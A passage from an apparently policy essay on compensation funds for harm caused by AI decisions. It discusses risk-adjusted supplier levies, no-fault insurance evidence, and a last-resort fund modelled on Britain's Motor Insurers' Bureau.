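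But levies can vary with risk. If each supplier paid for the harm its own systems caused, better testing would save it the full $90 million. Even if only half the levy depended on the supplier's own record, it would save $49.5 million, which is still more than the testing costs. New Zealand, which has had no-fault cover for accidental injuries since 1974, charges employers in dangerous industries more. The evidence on schemes without such adjustments is mixed. Cummins, Phillips and Weiss (2001) found more fatal accidents in American states with no-fault car insurance, while Loughran (2001) found no effect on accidents. Drivers also risk being hurt in the crashes they cause, so they have a reason to be careful that software companies lack.

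Setting a fair levy for AI would be harder than setting one for factories. A new model has no track record, and an existing model's record is a poor guide after a major update. A levy based on past claims would also reward suppliers for making it difficult to claim. It would be better to base the levy on the error rate in a random sample of decisions, although a sample would miss rare disasters.

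An AI fund therefore seems more useful as a last resort than as a replacement for liability. In Britain, the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which insurers fund, compensates people hit by uninsured or untraced drivers and can try to recover the money from the driver. An AI fund could likewise pay the victim first and then pursue the developer or the organisation that used the system. The invented agency's case wouldn't need a fund, because it's clear who stopped the benefits and the agency can afford to pay.
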